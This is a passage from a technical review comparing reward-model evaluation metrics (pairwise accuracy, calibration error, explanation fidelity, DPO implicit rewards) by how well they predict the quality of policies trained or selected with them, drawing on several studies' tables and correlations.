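The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 1178. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, although each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

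Accuracy predicted these scores best, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.77. Agreement with the ranking of language models barely predicted them. The Brier score had a correlation of −0.06, based on the figures in the table. Lower Brier scores are better, so the correlation would be strongly negative if the metric were a useful predictor.

The reward model Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as the voters did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting policy. Each language model appears in about 1,600 of the votes, so a reward model's mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out in the overall ranking.

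Frick and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests with automatically checked answers, where AUC and accuracy predicted the policies' scores better than measures taken from best-of-K curves. AUC had some predictive value even on benchmarks where the other measures had none. One likely reason is that AUC uses more of the data. A prompt with 16 correct and 16 incorrect responses gives 256 correct-incorrect pairs, of which the accuracy test sampled only five. The curves may matter more for online training, where the policy has more opportunity to overoptimise.

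The highest correlation, 0.80, came from scoring each reward model by its weakest areas. The researchers put accuracy in six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale and found that low quantiles of these scores predicted better than averages. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. But DPO doesn't involve the policy searching for weaknesses, so a simpler explanation is that the reward model produces many wrong labels in the categories where it is weak.

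Much of the evidence for accuracy depends on the two Athene models. The accuracies in the table correlate with the policies' scores at 0.71 across all nine reward models, but at 0.28 without the Athene models. The test also favours accuracy because the voters who judged the policies and the votes in the accuracy test came from the same website. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

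### Accuracy and calibration error against regret

Wen and colleagues compared more metrics under tighter control, using their ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels. The outcome measure was the normalised drop ratio, where higher is better.

Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a Spearman correlation with this outcome of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers then sampled new responses and compared several metrics on the same prompts.

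| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's rank correlation, five responses | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| True reward of the top-scored response of five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The ranking metrics are too close together to separate, but ECE is clearly worse than all of them. Its correlation with the drop ratio is close to zero. A lower ECE is better, so the correlation should be negative if ECE is useful, but Wen and colleagues report positive values and don't mention reversing the sign. If they didn't reverse it, the worse-calibrated reward models produced very slightly better policies.

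Picking one of the nine reward models at random would give the resulting policy an average reciprocal rank of 0.31. Picking by accuracy gave 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so it helped but often missed the best policy. Picking by expected calibration error (ECE) gave 0.36 for best-of-N, barely better than chance.

A higher correlation did not always mean that accuracy picked a better reward model. In a further experiment with PPO, raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased accuracy's Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.67 but lowered the average reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40. At a penalty of 0.10, the correlation was still 0.63, but the reciprocal rank had fallen to 0.38. Wen and colleagues think that the penalty makes training more stable, which helps accuracy predict the overall order, but also limits the best reward model's advantage over the others.

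### Why calibration error failed

The experiment was a weak test of whether calibration matters. Best-of-N does not depend on the scale of the scores, and the PPO runs in the main experiment had no KL penalty, so multiplying every score by a positive constant would not have changed which policy was best.

If two reward models have normally distributed noise and accuracies of 85% and 65%, the normal-noise formula implies that best-of-N achieves 89% of the available gain with the first and 45% with the second. Tripling the first model's scores and calibrating the second's makes the first badly overconfident, so it has the worse ECE even though it ranks responses much better. Calibrating the first and tripling the second gives the first the better ECE. With either model, best-of-N selects the same responses as it did before these changes. If either model can score better on a metric without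 any change in the outcome, that metric will be a poor predictor whenever scale varies between reward models for unrelated reasons.

Noisy training labels also complicate the calibration results. Wen and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with the true reward's ranking, which gives a definite winner for almost every pair, but most of the reward models were trained on partly flipped labels. If 15% of a reward model's training labels are wrong, it may reasonably learn to predict 85% for a clear case. If it ranks 95% of clear cases correctly, its ECE on them is 0.10. This error comes from the flipped labels, not from a fault in its ranking.

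These results are good evidence against choosing a reward model for best-of-N by its ECE. Calibration may still be useful with a fixed threshold, or in training where an uncorrected scale changes the effect of the KL penalty. Proper scores such as the Brier score and log loss might do better than ECE because they reward good ranking as well as calibration, but neither Wen and colleagues nor Frick and colleagues correlated these scores on response pairs with policy quality. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' tentative finding that reward models with equal validation loss withstood optimisation about equally well.

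### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts the optimised policy's behaviour better when it is measured on that policy's own responses. They sampled responses from four language models, including Llama-3-8B, the policy they later optimised. Accuracy on Llama's own responses had the highest correlation of the four for PPO (0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the others) but the lowest for best-of-N (0.64, compared with 0.68 to 0.70). Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, which come from many models, had a higher correlation than all four for best-of-N and was about average for PPO.

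This weakens the case for requiring on-policy pairs but doesn't refute it. The four language models were of similar size, and their responses may have been similar enough that it mattered little which model wrote them. All ten reward models also shared a base model and differed in label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on every model's responses. A reward model that specifically overrates one policy's style would be a harder test.

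In one study, how well a preference model's accuracy predicted policy performance depended more on the quality of the test responses than on their source. The study ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For PPO, accuracy predicted performance best when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-N, it did so when the preferred response was middling and the rejected one was poor.

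Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so its responses come to resemble the highest-ranked ones and errors among good responses matter more. This is plausible for PPO but harder to accept for best-of-N, because they selected from up to 1,280 responses, and with so many candidates the selection depends almost entirely on how the top responses are ordered.

Their most practical finding was that, for a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt usually worked better than having more prompts. The larger number of pairs helps explain this, since 5,000 responses make 2,500 pairs with two responses per prompt but 10,000 pairs with five. The advantage shrank as the test set grew, and the correlation levelled off beyond a few thousand responses.

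Extra pairs require no further annotation only if every response already has a score. Human annotators compare responses two at a time, and sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons. Wen and colleagues therefore simulated noisy annotators who could make a fixed number of comparisons. More responses per prompt still helped best-of-N, although the benefit soon faded when that number was small, and did not significantly help PPO. A developer who pays for each human comparison has less reason to collect long rankings than one who can check answers automatically.

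The choice of prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. A developer who wants to improve a policy's mathematics should therefore test the preference model on mathematics prompts.

The same advice failed for PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.15 with the mathematics outcome, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so an error in one category can change behaviour in another. Best-of-N has no such spillover because it handles each prompt separately.

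Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning. The Spearman correlation fell steadily under PPO as the share rose, but it was less sensitive under best-of-N. This suggests that test prompts should resemble the training prompts in style as well as subject.

### Good for selection, bad for training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison and gives the clearest contrast between selection and training. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones.

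One study tested whether a benchmark's scores predict best-of-N performance, using 113 reward models, some public and some the researchers' own. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is an open model at the supervised fine-tuning stage. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The average quality of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score.

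This result depended partly on the choice of policy. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference, and even the results on different downstream tests stopped correlating with one another. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when a policy's responses vary a lot in quality, and choosing a reward model with a good benchmark score may help very little when they don't.

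The study trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same policy each time, and measured average performance on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Group of reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
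| 2 built on Tulu, with different preference data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the trained policy. The reward model with the second-lowest score in that group gave the best PPO result of all. The benchmark did identify the deliberately bad reward models, but this is of limited use because a developer would rarely need a new benchmark to find a reward model trained on reversed labels.

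The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would give the highest best-of-16 score in the set, but only 54.5 after PPO. That is a selection regret of 6.2 points, compared with an average of 3.6 for a random choice.

Other accuracy benchmarks had the same problem. Across the 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the others they tried, including both parts of Frick and colleagues' test. Switching to another accuracy benchmark is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

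Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The requirement was surprisingly strict in this experiment, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct derive from the same base model and differ only in later training. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they started from, which might contribute to the lineage effect, but they did not establish a mechanism. The evidence for the effect comes from three reward models, though it persisted when the researchers reran these models with a weaker KL penalty.

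A reward model's lineage may matter less for DPO than for PPO. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, the InternLM2-7B reward model produced the third-best of the nine policies, even though it belongs to a different model family from the Llama policy. A reward model used for DPO scores only the starting policy's responses, whereas one used for PPO keeps scoring new responses as the policy changes.

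Malik and colleagues tried various training settings for each reward model and reported the best intermediate checkpoint. This is a reasonable way to measure what a reward model can achieve with careful supervision, but it hides any later decline. The nearly equal results in the first group therefore don't show that those reward models are equally resistant to overoptimisation.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

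Some preference models write an explanation before they say which response is better. *R-Align* calls a verdict spuriously correct if it matches the label but the explanation misses the real reason. In its example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the better response is the more sympathetic one. A preference model that chooses this response for its bullet points is correct on the pair, but a policy trained with that model may learn to write bullet points.

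Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each test pair, drawing on human comments where these existed, and then checked whether the judge's explanation contained the same decisive point. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation are right. RRM-32B chose correctly on 74.7% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, but 59% of its correct verdicts had a bad explanation, so its fidelity score is 30.6% (0.747 × 0.41).

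They then used several judges to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a fixed answer from another model. The reward was +1 if the policy won and −1 if it lost. Responses much longer than the fixed answer automatically lost. The table gives the policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The average was 53.9 before training.

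| Judge | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
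| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | collapsed |

On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the policies' averages was 0.37 for label accuracy and 0.95 for the fidelity score. On two other test sets, it was 0.38 and 0.22 for accuracy and 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity.

RRM-32B accounts for most of this difference. Its label accuracy was slightly higher than Qwen3-14B's, and the reward rose steadily during training with either judge, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Among the other six judges, the correlation is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, which is too small a difference to mean much with so few judges. The RRM-32B result should still count as evidence, because developers want to predict collapses like this one, but it is a single case, and many other features of that judge could explain it.

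The comparison also favored the fidelity score because the researchers had trained two of the judges specifically to give matching explanations. Each of these produced the best policy among judges of its size, which is evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence that the score would identify the best of several judges developed for other purposes.

On HelpSteer3, the judge with the highest label accuracy also had the highest fidelity and produced the best policy. Both metrics therefore had zero selection regret, despite label accuracy's low correlation.

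Explanations can be checked only for judges that write them, and an ordinary reward model outputs just a number. The results also depend on the checker. In a sample of 53 explanations, Gemini's decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 score of 0.90). For many pairs, however, there is more than one good reason to prefer a response, and *R-Align* acknowledges that a strict comparison could penalise a valid alternative.

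### How far to trust the correlations

A correlation of 0.77 across nine policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. Narrowing that interval to roughly 0.1 on either side would take about 60 policies. If *R-Align*'s correlations were computed from the seven judges in the table, the interval is −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity.

Two metrics can differ in how well they predict policy behavior even when the intervals around their correlations overlap, because both are compared against the same policies and some of the noise cancels in a direct comparison. A better test repeatedly resamples the reward models and recalculates the difference between the two correlations. With seven or nine reward models, though, a single unusual one can dominate this test too.

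Larger counts can be misleading. Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs are far from independent because they come from only ten reward models. The margins the study reports for its correlations, often about 0.04, come from repeatedly drawing new test responses and don't include variation from choosing different reward models. Malik and colleagues' 0.87 has an interval of 0.82 to 0.91 if one treats the 113 reward models as independent, but many share a base model or training data.

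*Personalized RewardBench*, the smallest of these comparisons, contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's criteria. The study used each of six reward models to select the best of 16 responses from a very small policy and to train that policy with PPO. A larger language model then judged the results by the same users' criteria. The benchmark's Spearman correlation with the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised test sets.

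These figures don't support the paper's claim that accuracy on its benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. With only six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings can change the coefficient by up to 0.29, which is more than the benchmark's lead over the earlier test sets in best-of-N. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow, about 3 percentage points either way, but they cover only the accuracy of each reward model and don't show that six models are enough to test the benchmark's predictions.

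It also reports an NDCG, a score from search-engine research, of 0.92 for best-of-N. An earlier test set got an NDCG of 0.66 with a rank correlation of only 0.09, so the 0.92 is less impressive than it looks beside the 0.26.

Trying many metrics makes it more likely that one will show a high correlation by chance. Frick and colleagues' main comparison includes at least 74 combinations of metric and category. If all 74 had no predictive value and were independent, the chance that at least one would reach a correlation of 0.77 with nine policies would be about 43%. The real chance is lower because the combinations overlap heavily, and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start. The 0.80 for the weakest categories deserves more caution, because Frick and colleagues varied the quantile and then reported where the correlation peaked.

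A narrow range of scores has the opposite effect and can hide a real relationship. If accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with policy quality across a wide variety of reward models, the expected correlation would be about 0.41 among reward models whose accuracies vary a third as much. The judges in *R-Align* all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so a low correlation for accuracy was likely even if accuracy is useful in general. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation for RewardBench scores, but they had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench.

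Malik and colleagues' PPO results show how strongly the range affects the answer:

- Among all 17 reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the PPO result.
- Leaving out the single worst reward model reduces it to 0.21.
- Among the 12 reward models that share both the policy's lineage and its preference data, it is 0.88.
- Without the three reversed-label models, the remaining nine have a correlation of −0.26.

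A developer choosing among competent candidates is in the same position as the last group, so the benchmark will help less than the high correlations from wide ranges suggest.

Random variation between training runs also limits how well any metric can predict policy quality. If half of the variance in policy quality came from the random seed, even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, so their design can't distinguish a better reward model from a luckier run. Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.61 in one experiment and 0.48 in another, with the same ten reward models and no KL penalty in both. They don't explain the difference, which may indicate how large the random variation is. The nine policies in Malik and colleagues' first group differ by at most 1.2 points, so probably no metric could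 rank them reliably.

### Results by metric and use

The table mixes Pearson and Spearman correlations from different sets of reward models, so comparisons within a study mean much more than comparisons between studies.

| Metric | Best-of-N | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.75 (Wen and colleagues) | PPO: 0.61 (Wen and colleagues), 0.22 to 0.38 (*R-Align*); DPO: up to 0.77 (Frick and colleagues) |
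| Accuracy against three alternatives | 0.87 (Malik and colleagues) | PPO: 0.72, or 0.21 without the worst reward model (Malik and colleagues) |
| Accuracy on personal preferences | 0.26 (*Personalized RewardBench*) | PPO: 0.37 (*Personalized RewardBench*) |
| Rank correlation over five responses | 0.67 (Wen and colleagues) | PPO: 0.69 (Wen and colleagues) |
| AUC on checkable answers | No result | DPO: among the best correctness measures (Frick and colleagues) |
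| Correct verdict with the right reason | No result | PPO: 0.92 to 0.96 (*R-Align*) |
| Agreement with a ranking of language models | No result | DPO: about 0 (Frick and colleagues) |
| Brier score for a ranking of language models | No result | DPO: −0.06 (Frick and colleagues) |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17, probably in the wrong direction (Wen and colleagues) | PPO: 0.06 (Wen and colleagues) |
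| Brier score or log loss on response pairs | No result | No result |
| Reward variance | No result | RLOO: 0.26 to 0.83 after one epoch (Razin and colleagues) |
| Harm-aware accuracy | No result | Policy gradient: below 0.4 (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) |

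## Implicit rewards in models trained directly on preferences

A developer can test a reward model before training a policy with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rules this out, because one network is both the preference model and the policy. Training on preference pairs changes the policy's probabilities, and only then can a developer calculate a reward from them. (Frick and colleagues used DPO only as a training method, with separate reward models supplying the labels.)

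Developers use this implicit reward to monitor training and choose a checkpoint. They also use it to score new responses, for instance to label pairs for another round of DPO. A metric that works for one of these purposes could fail for the other.

### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the usual goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty. Papers on DPO write the strength of the penalty as $\beta$. For a given reward $r$, the best policy has a known form:

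$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The starting model's probability for each response is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

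The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the difference between their rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on that difference. DPO therefore puts the first term, the implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that every trained policy is the optimum of its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because the reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. But the implicit reward also stays aligned with a policy that training has made worse, in which case it favours the worse responses. Agreement between the implicit reward and the policy is therefore no evidence about the true reward.

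### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training multiplied the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the trained policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. Win rate measures how often a judge prefers the policy's generated responses to another model's.

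Evaluators can switch from one metric to another without noticing. *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the starting model's probabilities to 1 when that model isn't available, which turns implicit-reward accuracy into ranking accuracy.

Here are two invented cases with $\beta = 0.1$. People prefer response A to response B in both.

| | A before → after | B before → after | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B |
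|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.110 | −0.051 |
| Case 2 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.01 | −0.069 | −0.300 |

In case 1, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still twice as likely to write B as A. In case 2, both accuracies count the pair as correct and the margin has grown from 0 to 0.23, yet both responses have become less likely. The total probability of all other responses has risen from 60% to 89%. The win rate depends mostly on those other responses, which neither accuracy measures.

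### Why training seldom flips a wrong ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared models' ranking accuracy with an ideal. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer A, a policy that optimised the DPO objective perfectly on the true preferences would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

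With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 4,800, so the ideal policy ranks A first unless the starting model favoured B by more than 4,800 to 1. Ratios that large can occur because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a response about a million times less likely. Even an ideal policy can therefore get some rankings wrong.

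On AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, four public models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, while the median ideal accuracy over a range of $\beta$ was 93% to 99%. Dividing each log probability by the response's length raised the models' accuracy to 53% or 54%, while the ideal was 73% to 98%.

Some of this gap is probably an artefact. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their raw probability. Probabilities can be adjusted for length, but no one samples from the adjusted ones. The formula also treats a unanimous vote as near certainty, which inflates the ideal if only a few people voted. Many public models have undocumented training data, so they may have learned from different preferences.

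A training experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids the last problem. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tracked pairs from the training set. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

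The reason is that DPO's loss measures change from the starting model. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, whether the starting model ranks it correctly or not. If the starting model makes B $e^c$ times as likely as A, the policy ranks A first only once the reward margin exceeds $\beta c$, or equivalently once

$$\text{loss} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

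where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In case 1 the starting model favoured B by 10 to 1, so the loss has to fall to 0.585, and it has only reached 0.616. For a pair with $c = 50$, it would have to fall to 0.007. By then the pair's pull on the policy, which is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, is about 75 times weaker than at the start.

How much this matters is debatable. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy, because developers sample from the policy and not from a ratio of probabilities, though they don't recommend it as a measure of model quality. But a policy will hardly ever write either response in a stored pair word for word, so the relative probability of the two responses has little direct effect on users.

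### When accuracy and win rate part

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from Pythia-2.8B at successive checkpoints. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the policy's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so a check for ordinary overfitting would have missed the decline in win rate. In a second experiment with nine versions of the loss, accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the starting model had a stronger influence.

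That result comes from one model and one dataset, but studies with other designs found a similar mismatch between accuracy and response quality. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true reward on four tasks. It compared offline policies, trained on stored pairs, with online policies, trained on their own fresh responses. It also tested how accurately each policy classified the stored pairs, taking the starting model into account. Offline policies were 60% to 70% accurate, while online policies stayed at about 50% or slightly below but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

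The metric also failed when the policies were tested on their own responses. None classified them significantly better than chance, even though an optimal policy should be able to.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers the widest range of settings, with three model sizes, seven values of $\beta$ and three training losses. For DPO, implicit-reward accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. For IPO, a variant, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss did not predict win rate any better. For DPO, that loss is the log loss of the implicit reward, so a proper score also failed to predict win rate.

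Accuracy can mislead when the policy can't represent every possible reward. Suppose response 1 is mediocre, response 2 is the best and response 3 is bad, and the policy has one adjustable number, which raises response 1's implicit reward and lowers response 2's by the same amount. If most training pairs compare responses 1 and 3, DPO will raise response 1's reward and so make response 2 less likely. Accuracy would still be high on test pairs drawn the same way. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses a three-response example with one adjustable number and shows that DPO can reverse a preference and lower the expected reward, depending on how often each pair appears in the data.

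### Falling probabilities

Case 2 is not unusual. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses on test data as well as training data. When both fall, other responses must become more probable, and the consequences depend on which ones do.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

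Their explanation is geometric. Training moves the policy along the difference between the internal vectors for the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may suit a third answer better than the preferred one. For longer responses, they add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response ($h^+$) and the rejected one ($h^-$), and calculate

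$$h^+\cdot h^- - \lVert h^+\rVert^2$$

A high score identifies pairs that are likely to push down the preferred response.

Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs with high scores prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards giving the preferred response a higher probability.

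A fall in the probability of the preferred responses isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on these responses first, so they resemble its own samples. The policy can't become more likely than the starting model to write all of those samples, so the average implicit reward of the preferred responses has to fall as the policy moves away from the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the win rate first rose as this average fell, and declined only after the average had fallen further.

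Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. Raising the probability of the better response or widening the margin did not reliably improve the win rate. Under DPO, very wide margins coincided with a decline in win rate after about 1,000 steps.

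### Choosing a checkpoint

Some developers nevertheless choose checkpoints by reward margin. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) selected the DPO checkpoint with the largest margin, although it measured the margin on newly generated pairs, where a shrinking margin can mean that the policy's responses have become nearly identical.

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, proposes using the sign of the chosen response's implicit reward as the validation metric instead. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent with 16 DPO settings, using pairs of actions from the agent's own successful and failed attempts, and published figures for three of the settings.

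| Setting | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best task reward of the 16 |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Near-total failure on banking tasks |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate, lower $\beta$ | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

Selecting by either margin or accuracy would have picked the worst of the three policies. The sign of the implicit reward worked, and it is a more plausible metric for this agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot has many good ways to answer, but an agent that becomes less likely to take an action that worked may have no good substitute. The sign may also only reflect how far each policy had moved. Tang tested one model, reported no error bars, and evaluated the agent on the tasks it was trained on.

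Shi and colleagues suggest two other warning signs that don't need preference labels. Both use the policy's ten most likely next tokens. The entropy over these tokens rises at first as training lowers the probability of preferred responses. If it then falls, that suggests other tokens are taking over. A fall in the top ten's combined probability means that the output is becoming more random. Both signs accompanied declining performance in Shi and colleagues' runs.

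Distance from the starting model has the most consistent relation to win rate, but win rate doesn't simply rise or fall with distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that in runs with a loose KL constraint, win rate often peaked after a quarter of the data. Where the peak fell varied with model size and training loss, so a developer can use KL to decide when to start checking win rate, but not when to stop training. Since the policy already exists at every checkpoint, the developer can check it by sampling and judging a few hundred responses. This requires far fewer resources than the full training run that a reward model's developer would need for the same information.

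### Scoring new responses

When an implicit reward is used to label other responses, its accuracy matters in the same way as an explicit reward model's. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data, starting from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, with an average lead of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7.

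Lin and colleagues also tested how each kind of reward affects a policy. DPO raised a 2-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. Higher accuracy went with a better policy here, but the comparison covers only two preference models and one policy.

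*RMGAP* shows a larger gap for two public models built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The explicit reward model chose the response that matched a user's stated preferences in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one usually raises the others. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of particular tokens, and tokens that could fill the same place compete for probability, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely, even though they mean the same thing.

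In a controlled test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both scored 100% on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models trained on ordinary preference data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
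|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is a clear exception, and Razin and colleagues don't identify its cause. The first row also conflicts with the tie that Lin and colleagues found on held-out pairs. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the size of the gap isn't a fixed property of implicit rewards.

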